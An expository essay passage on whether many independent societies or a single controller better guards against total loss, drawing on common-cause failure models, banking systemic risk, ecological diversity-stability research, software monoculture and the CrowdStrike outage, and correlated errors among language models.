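Variance measures how widely results spread, whereas the argument about civilization concerns the chance of losing everything. Suppose five societies each have a 10% chance of failing in a given century. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If there were only one society, with the same 10% risk, the chance of losing everything would be 10,000 times as high.

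Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a shared shock that destroys all five, such as a plague that none of them can stop. To keep each society's total risk at 10%, its separate risk must be slightly lower, at 1 in 11. The chance that all five fail is then:

1% + 99% × (1/11)⁵ = 1.0006%

The shared shock accounts for almost all of this, and adding societies does nothing to reduce it.

| Number of societies | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 1% shared shock |
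|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0000% |

With the shared shock, going from one society to three removes nearly all the risk that adding societies can remove. Lowering the risk further requires addressing the shock itself or making the societies different enough that some would survive it.

Correlation is a poor warning of this danger. In the example with the shared shock, the correlation between the failures of any two societies is only about 0.09. By Markowitz's formula, that makes the number of failures about 17% more variable than if the societies were independent. But the shared shock makes total failure a thousand times as likely. Societies can therefore look nearly independent in ordinary times, when failures come one by one, and still be exposed to a rare event that would destroy them all.

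Not knowing the true risk has a similar effect. Suppose the five societies are independent and all have the same chance of failing, but nobody knows whether it is 1% or 19%, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The average risk is still 10%, but the chance that all five fail is about 12 in 100,000 instead of 1, because the societies may all be more fragile than they seem. Very small probabilities of total failure are believable only with good evidence for both the separate risks and their independence.

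### How engineers measure shared failures

Engineers face the same problem of common-cause failure when they install backup equipment, such as a second pump in a power station. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. They add that the nuclear industry has led the work on them since the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

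The example of the five societies follows the simplest engineering model, which uses beta for the fraction of a part's failures that come from a shared cause. Each society's 10% risk includes 1 percentage point of shared risk, so beta is 0.1. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software company's manual, explains that the model assumes the shared cause disables every part in the group and ignores the chance that several parts fail separately at the same time. The chance that all five societies fail separately adds only 0.0006 percentage points to the risk of total failure.

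The model cannot represent a shock that destroys three societies out of five. The alpha-factor model allows for such partial losses by counting failures of each size separately. For groups of a given size, alpha-2 is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly two parts. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses American reactor records from 2006 to 2020 to estimate alpha-2 at about 1.1% for failures to start in pairs of motor-driven pumps.

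If each of two pumps fails once in a thousand attempts, and only one in a hundred of those failures also stops the other pump, both fail once in 100,000 attempts, ten times as often as they would if they were independent. Shared causes matter more as each part becomes more reliable, because separate failures then hardly ever coincide. This limits how far independent societies can be made safe by improving each one, since better government reduces their separate risks and the risk that remains is mostly shared.

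The cause of a failure affects how likely it is to be shared. For the pumps, the alpha-2 figure rises to about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris, fire or extreme temperature, compared with about 1.9% for human errors such as bad maintenance and 1.5% for errors of design or construction. For reactor equipment in general, Ma and colleagues start by assuming, based on past data, that faults inside a part, such as wear, are about half as likely as the average failure to be shared. A society's internal decay may likewise be less likely than a change in climate to affect other societies, though this is only an analogy.

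Analysts look for similarities between parts to decide which might fail together. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups parts that share features such as task, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Engineers also generally expect equipment in different reactor units to be less closely linked than equipment within one unit. Idaho National Laboratory plans to study this difference for diesel generators, pumps and water screens.

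These estimates rest on decades of records, but deciding what counts as a shared failure still takes engineering judgement, as Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) acknowledge in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*. American reactors had about 33 such events a year between 1997 and 2001 but about three a year between 2017 and 2020, so recent data are also scarce. Nobody has a comparable record for civilizations, so the 1% shock in the example is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

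### When one controller is safer

A single controller has no other society to fall back on, so the chance of total failure is simply its own chance of failing. Call that q. Let c be the chance of the shared shock and p the separate risk of each of N societies. The controller is safer against total failure if:

q < c + (1 − c)pᴺ

With the numbers above, the break-even point is about 1%. If the five societies' risks were fully independent, c would be zero, and the controller would be safer only if its own risk were below 1 in 100,000, which hardly anyone would expect of a government or a machine. But if the societies faced a 5% chance per century of perishing together, a controller with a 4% risk would be safer, even though 4% is alarmingly high. Comparing the two therefore requires an estimate of the shared risk in a divided world as well as of the controller's own risk.

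An asteroid that would destroy five separate societies would presumably destroy a unified one too. If the controller faces the same 1% shared risk and can also make a fatal error of its own, its total risk is above 1%. It is safer than the five societies only if it prevents some of the shared disasters. If it cut the shared risk from 1% to 0.4%, perhaps by stopping an arms race or organising a defence against asteroids, it would be safer as long as the chance of its own fatal error was below about 0.6%.

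Bostrom and the defenders of a divided world disagree here because he expects a controller to solve coordination problems that would otherwise threaten everyone, while they expect its errors to do more harm than it prevents. Premise 5, the claim that one controller brings a greater expected loss than independent societies, needs evidence about both the harm prevented and the harm done, which the mathematics doesn't provide. The calculation also assumes that no society can destroy the others, which may be false if weapons are powerful enough.

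### Why total loss has to count for more

In the example, diversification does not make any individual safer. A person's chance of living in a society that fails is 10% whether there is one society, five independent ones or five that share a shock. The case for diversification therefore depends on the further claim that losing all five societies is more than five times as bad as losing one.

How much worse total loss must be depends on how well the controller governs. Suppose its risk is 8% a century, against 10% for each independent society. The controller then has the lower expected loss, 0.4 societies per century instead of 0.5. But it also has an 8% chance of total loss, against about 1% for the divided world with its shared shock. The divided world is better overall if total loss does additional harm, beyond the societies themselves, equal to losing more than about 1.4 societies. That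 is a low threshold if total loss means there will be no later generations.

The controller would be better by both measures if its risk were below 1%, and worse by both if its risk were above 10%. Between those figures, the choice depends on how much worse one thinks total loss is than the sum of the individual losses. Someone who cares only about people now alive may see little reason to think it is any worse. Someone who also counts the future people who would otherwise have lived may think the additional loss is enormous, in which case the break-even point is close to 1%.

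The practical reason to treat total loss differently is that survivors can rebuild after a partial loss. If survivors among the five independent societies always resettle fallen ones before the next century begins, civilization ends only when all five fail in the same century, which would take ten million years on average. A single society with the same 10% risk per century would last a thousand years on average. If survivors never resettle the fallen societies, the last of the five will be gone after about 2,200 years on average, only about twice as long as a single society would last.

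Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from resettlement, as with the butterflies that recolonise empty meadows. But a 1% chance per century of losing all five societies at once cuts the average survival time from ten million years to about ten thousand. These figures assume that the risks stay constant for implausibly long periods, so they are not a forecast for humanity, but they show how much the benefits of separate societies, outside help and freedom from shared shocks depend on one another.

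### Ruin and long-run growth

When results multiply from one period to the next, losses also do more harm than the average result shows. A gamble that is equally likely to raise a person's wealth by 50% or cut it by 40% has an average gain of 5%. But a player who stakes everything each time, and wins once and loses once, is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, so wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per round.

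The geometric mean measures growth in such cases. Over ten rounds, it is the tenth root of the product of the ten growth factors. In mathematical terms, ruin is a factor of zero, which makes the product zero however large the later factors are.

Diversification here raises typical growth as well as reducing the swings. If the player divides the money equally between two independent gambles of this kind every round, typical wealth shrinks by only 0.2% per round. With three gambles, it grows by 1.6%. The average gain per round is 5% in every case, but smaller swings reduce compound growth less. If the gambles always won and lost together, dividing the money among them would make no difference.

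Some desert plants protect themselves from ruin in a similar way. They live for one year, and only some of their seeds germinate after the next rain, while the others stay dormant in the soil for a later year. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Suppose a seed that germinates in a good year produces ten new seeds, a drought in one year out of five kills every seedling, and dormant seeds always survive. If all the seeds germinate at once, their number grows eightfold a year on average, but the line dies out in the first drought, so it has only an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

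If one-fifth of the seeds stay dormant, the number of seeds grows 8.2-fold in a good year and falls to one-fifth in a drought. The arithmetic mean drops from 8 to 6.6, but the geometric mean rises from zero to about 3.9. The population grows less in good years, but a drought no longer wipes it out.

Diversification does not always require many independent actors. Seeds from one plant can have nearly identical genes and still germinate in different years, so a single lineage can hedge against drought. A prudent controller might hedge in the same way, for instance by trying a new technology in one region before allowing it elsewhere. But staggered germination protects the seeds only from threats that come and go. A fungus that kills dormant seeds could still destroy the whole line, and a controller that chose all the experiments could make the same mistake in all of them.

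The geometric mean also does not prove that everyone should avoid ruin whatever the sacrifice. After ten years, the plant whose seeds all germinate at once has about a billion descendants on average, nearly seven times as many as the plant that hedges, because the 11% of lines that survive become enormous. Someone who wanted only to maximise the expected number of seeds would accept the 89% chance of extinction. Most people would not accept those odds for a civilization, but their refusal is a judgement about what matters, which cannot be derived from the formula.

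### Safe banks in a fragile system

Diversification by individual banks can endanger the banking system as a whole. Haldane, a central banker, and May, an ecologist, explain this with a deliberately simple model in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). The model has N banks and N kinds of asset, whose values move independently. Each asset has a small probability, e, of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail.

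If each of N banks holds a different asset, each bank fails with probability e and all of them fail with probability eᴺ. If every bank instead follows the standard advice and divides its money equally among all N assets, the banks become identical, so either none fails or all do. The probability that all fail is then Nᴺeᴺ/N!, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. One way to reach this formula is to assume that each asset is equally likely to end anywhere between worthless and its full value, and that a bank fails if the average value of its assets falls below the fraction e.

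With five banks and a 10% risk for each asset, diversification cuts the chance that a given bank fails from 10% to 0.026%. But the chance that all five fail rises 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%, so a prudent choice by each bank makes the whole system more likely to collapse.

Taken alone, these numbers make a weaker case against identical banks than one might expect. With identical banks, the expected number of failures falls from one every two periods to roughly one in 770. Specialised banks would be better only if a total collapse carried an additional cost equal to that of about 2,000 single failures. That might be true of a banking system on which the whole economy relies, but the model does not establish it.

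The simple model also ignores the effects that real banks have on one another. A failing bank may have to sell its assets quickly, which lowers the price of the same assets at other banks. Haldane and May point out that such losses grow as more banks fail. Losses on loans between banks tend to weaken as they spread, because each failed bank's losses are divided among several creditors. But when one bank hoards cash and stops lending, others may do the same, and this shock does not weaken in the same way. Banks with identical holdings are therefore more dangerous to one another than five isolated societies with identical crops would be.

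The paper argues that this happened before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks borrowed more from wholesale markets, bought similar packages of loans and managed the risks with the same kind of model. The paper concludes that "homogeneity bred fragility". Its evidence that diversity would have helped is weaker. The five largest banks had become more concentrated and were in serious trouble, while the top five hedge funds were less concentrated and much less troubled. The paper calls this evidence tentative, and banks and hedge funds differ in many other ways.

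In the model of *Systemic Risk Analysis of Multi-Layer Financial Network System* (2022), the risk to the banking system rises when a bank puts a larger share of its assets into one market, and the paper recommends diversifying. This is compatible with the previous result, because the fragility of a bank with all its money in one market does not imply that every bank should hold the same mixture.

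Banks can instead diversify in different ways. Suppose there are two banks and four independent assets, each with the same 10% risk as before. If each bank holds a single, different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If each holds a different pair, those chances fall to 2% and 0.04%. If both spread their money equally over all four, each has only a 0.11% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is also 0.11%, because they hold the same assets. Holding different pairs therefore gives the best protection against joint failure, though each bank is more likely to fail than if it held all four. A bank that considers only its own safety will choose all four, so regulators may have to reward it for holding different assets from the other bank.

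Haldane and May suggest that regulators pay attention to this kind of diversity and require larger reserves from the banks whose failure would do the most harm. They favour dividing the system into modules, so that losses in one part do not spread to the rest. They also propose a central clearing house for complicated financial contracts, which would replace a tangle of links between banks with one hub. This would help only if the hub were extremely robust, because a weak one would be a new single point of failure.

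It is unclear how far the banking result extends, even within finance. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2021) applies the concern about similarity to insurers that use the same risk models, and warns that similar portfolios could worsen a wave of selling. But it cites a stress test by Park and Xie, who found that the default of one large reinsurer would do very limited damage to the American market. Governments can also rescue financial firms, as the US government did when the insurer AIG ran short of cash in 2008, but a whole civilization would have no such rescuer.

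## What ecology has found about diversity and stability

Ecologists have argued since the 1950s about whether a community of many species is more stable than a simple one, partly because "stability" has several meanings. Suppose a meadow usually grows 100 tonnes of plants a year and a drought cuts that to 60. The size of the drop measures how well the meadow resists drought, and the time it takes to return to 100 tonnes measures how fast it recovers. Ecologists can also measure how steady growth is over many years, usually by dividing average yearly growth by the standard deviation. None of these figures measures species loss, because the meadow could return to 100 tonnes after losing half its species.

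More species can improve one kind of stability and reduce another. Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, conclude that "there is no universal diversity–stability relationship". They cite microbial communities in which those with more species resisted experimental warming less but had a steadier total over time. Most of the ecological evidence is about how steady a total stays, whereas the argument about civilization is about survival.

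### Elton's simple communities and May's random ones

The British zoologist Charles Elton made the classic case for diversity in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958). He argued that simple communities are more easily upset than rich ones and more open to invading species. His evidence included pest outbreaks, which seemed more common on farmland than in natural vegetation, and the damage that introduced species did on remote islands with few native ones. Because Elton already drew on crop pests, anyone who cites both failed crops and Elton is partly counting the same evidence twice. Farms and islands also differ from forests in ways other than their number of species, since farmers plough and fertilise, and many island animals evolved without predators.

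Many ecologists thought that complexity itself protected ecosystems, because if one species disappeared from a large network, the others would have many ways to adjust. Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, attacked this view in a short 1972 paper, *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes the paper as something of a polemic.

May imagined S species whose populations would stay constant if nothing disturbed them. Left alone, a species that strays slightly from its usual level returns to it at a rate of 1. Each species also affects any other with probability C, called the connectance. The effects are random, with an average of zero and a typical strength of σ. May asked whether a small disturbance would die out or grow. In a large community, it almost certainly dies out if:

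σ√(SC) < 1

If σ√(SC) is greater than 1, some disturbances almost certainly grow. Each species has about SC others acting directly on it. Because these effects are random, they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. The community is stable as long as this combined effect is weaker than each species' tendency to return to its usual level.

The proof uses the matrix that lists every species' effect on every other. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink, and a pattern grows if its rate has a positive real part. For a large random matrix, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with radius σ√(SC). When the radius exceeds 1, the disc extends past zero and some disturbances grow.

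If σ is 0.5 and one possible link in ten exists, the limit is 40 species. But this limit depends heavily on the assumption that species interact at random. *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) shows that it rises to about 300 species if every interacting pair consists of a predator and its prey. In such pairs, an increase in predators reduces the prey, which then limits the predators.

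May concluded that lasting ecosystems cannot be random, not that rainforests must collapse. He urged ecologists to look for the "devious strategies" that keep ecosystems stable. One such strategy may be division into groups. With the same strength and connectance as before, a community of 100 species has a σ√(SC) of about 1.6 and is unstable. If it consisted of four groups of 25 with no links between them, the value within each group would be about 0.8, and every group would be stable.

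Later theorists have questioned how general the result is. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) shows that stability can increase with the number of species and the strength of their interactions, even in some random systems. It also contrasts species-rich rainforests, which tend to be steady, with Arctic communities, whose populations often fluctuate widely. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026), which takes its title from May's paper, disputes his broad conclusion using mathematical methods that had not been developed in the early 1970s.

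May's model is a poor argument for uniformity because the instability comes from the links between species. A hundred species that never affected one another would be stable. If the model applies to human societies, it suggests that many closely linked societies may be unstable together, whether or not their customs differ.

### The grassland experiments

Natural meadows with more species may also have better soil, so comparing them cannot show whether diversity itself affects stability. For *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) therefore randomly assigned 168 plots at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, each nine metres square, to have 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, drawn at random from a list of 18 prairie perennials. Every plot received the same mass of seed. They weeded out other plants three or four times a year, and each August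 from 1996 to 2005 they cut and weighed strips of vegetation. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over the decade.

Total plant growth was about 70% steadier in the plots with 16 species than in those with one, so Elton was right about the total in this grassland. But the more species shared a plot, the more each one's mass varied from year to year. The 16-species plots also had 180% more plant mass on average between 2001 and 2005 than the single-species plots.

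Later work mostly agrees that the total across all species tends to be steadier where there are more species. *Consistently positive effect of species diversity*, a 2021 meta-analysis covering many kinds of organism and ecosystem, finds this pattern. It also finds that where there are more species, single populations tend to be less steady on land but steadier in water. *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities* (Pan, Hautier and colleagues, 2026) finds that more species tend to destabilise individual plant populations in natural ecosystems worldwide, especially populations of the dominant species.

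A farmer who needs hay cares only about the total amount. When one grass species declines, its neighbours use the light and water it leaves, and their growth makes up for part of the loss. The growth of one human society would not make up for the collapse of another in the same way, so a result about total plant mass is weaker evidence about societies than it first appears.

The evidence about sudden shocks is also less favourable to diversity. Tilman and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which an eight-week drought destroyed about the same proportion of plant mass in plots with few species as in plots with many. They suggest that the benefit of diversity becomes consistent only over longer periods. A survey of alpine grasslands on the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau, combined with worldwide data, supports this: the measured effect of plant diversity grows with the length of observation and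 levels off after about 10 to 13 years, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Study Reveals Biodiversity's Stabilizing Effect Strengthens Over Time* (2026).

Steadiness and resistance are related, however. In *Predicting temporal stability and resilience from resistance and recovery*, Isbell, Mori and colleagues (2026) used a quarter-century of data from the world's longest-running biodiversity experiment. They could predict long-term steadiness with moderate accuracy from resistance in a single year, and a grassland's resistance to drought from how steady it had been beforehand. This gives some reason to trust a good record in ordinary years. But prairie plants have lived through many droughts, and the same record may be little help in predicting how they would resist a disease that has never reached them.

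### Insurance or averaging?

One explanation for the steadier totals is the insurance hypothesis, which Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau set out in 1999. A species that seems redundant in normal years may do well when conditions change and the dominant species do badly. Suppose one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry year, and another does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally common, a field of either grass alone averages 6 tonnes, but a field split evenly between them yields 6 tonnes every year. If the better-suited grass can also spread into the space that the other leaves, the yield can approach 10 tonnes in both kinds of year, so diversity may make yields higher on average as well as steadier.

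The hypothesis was hard to confirm outside models. In *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance*, Bouvier, Venail and colleagues (2012) still described the evidence for it as scarce and controversial.

Daniel Doak and colleagues had already pointed out in 1998 that steadier totals might not need a special biological explanation. Averaging would steady a varied meadow just as it steadies a varied share portfolio in Markowitz's formula.

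Tilman and two co-authors replied in the same year that averaging does not guarantee a steadier total. It depends on how much a species' variance shrinks when the species becomes less abundant. Suppose variance is proportional to average mass raised to a power z. If N species vary independently and share a fixed total mass equally, the variance of the total is proportional to:

N × (1/N)ᶻ = N¹⁻ᶻ

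Adding species doesn't change the variance if z is 1, but if z is 2, sixteen species have one-sixteenth of the variance of one. In the Cedar Creek plots z was 1.60, so sixteen species that met these conditions would be about 2.3 times as steady as one. They were actually 1.7 times as steady, presumably because some species were much more common than others and all of them shared the same weather.

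By this calculation, averaging alone could explain more than the whole effect, which supports much of Doak's argument. Tilman and colleagues attribute part of the stability to the greater plant mass in species-rich plots, but they found no sign that one species' gains offset another's losses more strongly as the number of species rose.

The most thorough recent evidence on this dispute comes from a 2025 study of 34 grassland experiments in Europe and North America. In *Stabilizing effects of biodiversity arise from species-specific dynamics rather than interspecific interactions*, Meng, Luo and colleagues calculated how steady each mixture would have been if its species had fluctuated exactly as they did when growing alone, then compared these hypothetical mixtures with the real ones. Most of the gain in steadiness was already present in the hypothetical mixtures. In the real mixtures, interactions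 between species made each species vary more but also made the species less likely to rise and fall together, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

Averaging still protects anyone who depends on the total. The species don't have to help one another, as long as they fluctuate differently. Doak's point and the insurance hypothesis are therefore more alike than they seem, because fluctuations average out when species respond differently to the weather.

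### Rice, salmon and national harvests

Farmers in China's Yunnan province planted mixtures of rice varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, to control a fungal disease called rice blast. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) compared the mixtures with control plots of a single variety. Blast on susceptible varieties was 94% less severe when they grew among resistant ones, and their yield was 89% higher. By the end of the two years the farmers had stopped using fungicides, according to ECHO, an agricultural development organisation.

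Less disease was probably not the only reason for the higher yield. The susceptible glutinous rice was taller than the hybrid rice around it and may have caught more light. Rice Today describes a 2001 trial in Sichuan where drought kept blast rare, yet mixed fields still yielded half a tonne to a tonne more per hectare than hybrid rice alone. After a rainstorm there, glutinous rice grown alone fell over but stayed upright in the mixture. ECHO notes that some combinations of varieties failed to control blast. The successful ones included resistant plants, and the potato growers of 1845 apparently could not have found resistant potatoes in Europe.

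Variety within a species can make its numbers more stable. The sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay, Alaska, belong to several hundred populations that spawn in different places, return at different times and spend different lengths of time at sea. Daniel Schindler and his colleagues estimated in 2010 that yearly returns vary 2.2 times less than they would if all the fish formed one uniform population. According to Scientific American, without this diversity poor returns would close the fishery every two to three years, instead of about once every 25 years.

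Several hundred fully independent populations of equal size would make returns far more than 2.2 times steadier. If variability here means the standard deviation, about five would be enough to reach that figure. The salmon populations must therefore share many of their good and bad years, or a few large ones must dominate the total. Their limited independence still makes closures about ten times rarer.

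Salmon farther south have lost some of this protection. Over 40 years, more than 90% of the Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin in the north-western United States came to rise and fall more closely together. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, note that hatchery breeding expanded over the same period. They found no similar rise in synchrony among the Bristol Bay populations. The timing does not prove that hatcheries were the cause. If they were, this would be a rare measured example of premise 1, because common management would have made separate populations respond more similarly.

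Carlson and Satterthwaite found that in California's Central Valley, having separate salmon populations made returns to a single river basin somewhat steadier. But combining the basins added no further stability, because so many of the fish return to the Sacramento. A large number of units offers little protection if one unit makes up most of the total.

Whole countries can also benefit from growing several crops. Delphine Renard and Tilman (2019) examined 50 years of harvests of 176 crops in 91 countries, and defined a severe shortage as a fall of at least 25% in a country's combined yield in a year. The University of Minnesota's *Stabilizing nations’ food production through crop diversity* reports that such shortages occurred about once every eight years in countries with some of the lowest crop diversity and about once a century in those with some of the highest. Countries that grew their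 crops in more even amounts did better than those where a few crops dominated. The study was observational, and countries with varied crops may differ in other ways, but the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for irrigation, fertiliser and weather.

Other researchers think the number of crops is only part of the explanation. Egli and colleagues (2020) stress that crops must also have good and bad years at different times, according to the University of Göttingen. In Russia, Australia and Argentina, harvests of different crops rise and fall together and production is unstable. Crops worldwide are also becoming more synchronised. Egli, Mehrabi and Seppelt later found that diversity helps less where farmers grow the same crop over large patches of land. Crop diversity also helps large countries more than small ones, according to an analysis of 131 nations summarised by TABLE, a forum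 on food systems, presumably because large countries grow crops in more kinds of weather.

### Forests of a single species

Some natural forests consist mostly of one species yet have lasted for centuries. In parts of the Congo Basin, the tree *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* dominates the canopy over large areas, often beside mixed forest. Lodgepole pine covers whole landscapes in western North America. Pando, a stand of aspen in Utah, is even more uniform. Its tens of thousands of stems grow from one root system and are clones, like Lumper potatoes, yet biologists believe the stand is thousands of years old.

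These examples show that uniform populations do not always collapse quickly, but they are weaker evidence that uniformity is safe, because we see only the stands that survived. American chestnuts were also abundant for thousands of years before an imported fungus destroyed them. Long survival shows that a species can cope with the fires, droughts and pests of its own region, but it is little evidence that the species can survive threats from elsewhere.

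Most of these forests are also less uniform than a field of clones, because trees that grow from seed differ genetically. Some of the forests survive by regrowing after damage rather than resisting it. A fire can kill nearly every lodgepole pine over a wide area, but many of the pines carry sealed cones that open in the heat and release seed onto the burnt ground. This seed would not help against a disease that also killed the seedlings.

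A dominant species can make the whole community steadier. In a field experiment with Canada goldenrod, *A Dominant Plant Species and Insects Independently and Interactively Shape Plant Community* reports that total plant mass varied more over time where ecologists had removed the goldenrod. Part of that variation came from other plants growing to fill the gap, so the result does not show that the remaining plants were in danger. But removing a dominant species can itself be a disturbance, at least for a time.

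### When variety protects

Variety protects against a threat only if the units respond to it differently. Ecologists call these differences response diversity, and *Combining field experiments and predictive models* treats them as necessary for the insurance effect. *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability* extends the idea from simple plant communities to food webs. The differences that matter may be hard to see. In the Tibetan and worldwide grassland data, the best predictor of long-term stability was how distantly related the plants were, which explained up to 36% of the variation and predicted stability better than the number of species did.

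An experiment by Kunze and colleagues shows why adding species does not always make a community more stable. They grew five species of diatom, a kind of single-celled alga, alone and in combinations, and exposed them to rising or fluctuating temperatures. They then compared the stability of each combination with what they would predict from how its species responded alone. The gain over the prediction was greatest with two species and smaller with four or five. When the temperature rose gradually, the mixtures with the most species were less stable than predicted. Species that grew best at 24°C helped a community cope with warming, while those that grew best in cooler water made it less stable.

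The damage must also not spread easily from one unit to another. A blast spore from a susceptible rice plant is less likely to infect another plant if most of the neighbouring plants are resistant. In May's model, breaking the links between groups can turn an unstable community into several stable ones. Response diversity helps little if one unit's failure makes the others fail, even those that would have survived the original threat.

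Bouvier and colleagues explain that, under the insurance hypothesis, the benefit is greatest when species can move between places at a moderate rate. If they move too little, species suited to new conditions may never arrive, and if they move too much, the places can become alike. But helpful and harmful things often travel by the same route, as new banana plants and Panama disease did.

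## Shared faults in software and AI models

Software spreads in much the same way, because the channel that delivers a fix to millions of computers can also deliver a fault. Computing is also the closest example of deliberate uniformity that researchers have measured. Copies of a program are identical, which even cloned potatoes are not, and researchers can give hundreds of programs the same task and count how often they fail together.

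### One operating system, one faulty file

Geer, Pfleeger and five colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that the dominance of Microsoft's Windows operating system endangered computing as a whole. An attack that works on one Windows machine will usually work on others, so a self-spreading program can infect most of a network. "The goal must be to break the monoculture", they wrote, according to Ward's *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (2003). EDRi, a European digital rights group, quotes their view that avoiding monoculture in operating systems was "just as reasonable and obvious as avoiding monoculture in farming". Geer and his colleagues wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy.

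Daniel Geer, a security expert with a doctorate in biostatistics, lost his job at the security company @stake over the report. The company said he had not obtained its approval, while the NZ Herald noted that Microsoft was apparently a major client. The newspaper compared Windows to the Irish potato, but the maize of 1970 is a closer match, because offices that differed in almost everything else shared one component that few of their staff ever thought about.

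In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), Geer argued that an organisation can either embrace monoculture, because identical machines let it manage risk consistently, or abandon it to survive. He estimated that about 30% of the laptops at security conferences ran Apple's system and 35% ran Linux, and he saw almost no chance of failures cascading among them. A flaw in one system could still disable about a third of the laptops, but the rest would keep working.

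Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider defended a version of the first option in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They argued that the usual warning is too simple, because many attacks exploit mistakes in how people set up their machines, which become rarer when everyone runs one well-understood system. They recommended automated diversity as a defense against flaws in the code itself. A computer can give each copy of a program a different internal layout without changing what the program does, and an attack written for one layout will probably fail on another.

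Microsoft had already chosen this approach. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company announced "code-scrambling diversity" for its next system, Windows Vista, and that Geer felt "total vindication". Scrambling adds variety to a monoculture with little effort, but it helps only against attacks that depend on the layout. Every copy still follows the same instructions, so a mistake in them affects every copy.

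A mistake of that kind stopped about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the innermost part of Windows. That morning it sent its customers a small file describing new forms of attack to look for. The file called for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program read past the end of the list, Windows crashed, and on most machines it crashed again after every restart. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems they needed.

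Fewer than 1% of Windows computers failed, but many of them belonged to large organisations that other people depended on. Apple and Linux machines were unaffected. The outage combined a monoculture with a single point of failure, like the identical pumps run from one control room. The failed computers all ran the same program, and one company could change it everywhere at once.

CrowdStrike also issued the repair centrally. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes and sent a corrected one through the same channel, which protected every machine that had not yet received the faulty version. But most crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the corrected file, so technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty one by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% of the usual number of computers were running again within ten days.

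Uniformity made this recovery easier in one respect, because one diagnosis and one set of instructions worked on every machine. Thousands of unrelated faults would have taken far longer to understand. But the recovery also needed working computers elsewhere, people who could reach the broken ones, and a company willing to admit its error. The first two are forms of outside help, which a world under one controller would lack, according to premise 4.

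### Do separate makers make separate mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to have different people each write their own version of the software. Engineers of safety systems once hoped that several programmers working separately from the same specification would make independent mistakes, so that a majority vote among their programs would almost always be right.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. Yet two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. In two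 cases, eight versions failed together.

Some of the students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that appeared on the same awkward inputs. Although the versions had no faulty part in common, they all addressed the same problem, and some parts of it were hard for everyone. Using several versions can still be useful, because most failures affected only one program, but engineers cannot calculate the safety of a vote by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

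Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, allow the same test on a much larger scale. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the first leaderboard, models that picked wrong answers at random would have agreed 12.7% of the time, but the pairs agreed 42.3% of the time on average. On the second, the figures were 33% and 60%.

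Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. A shared underlying design added 7.6 points on the first, where the designs were public. But the more accurate two models were, the more alike their errors were, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. One model from Google and one from Writer, a much smaller company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a buyer who chose both for variety would have gotten very little.

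The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two well-informed people would also tend to choose the same ones. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error. This would happen most often with the best models, which also show the highest measured agreement.

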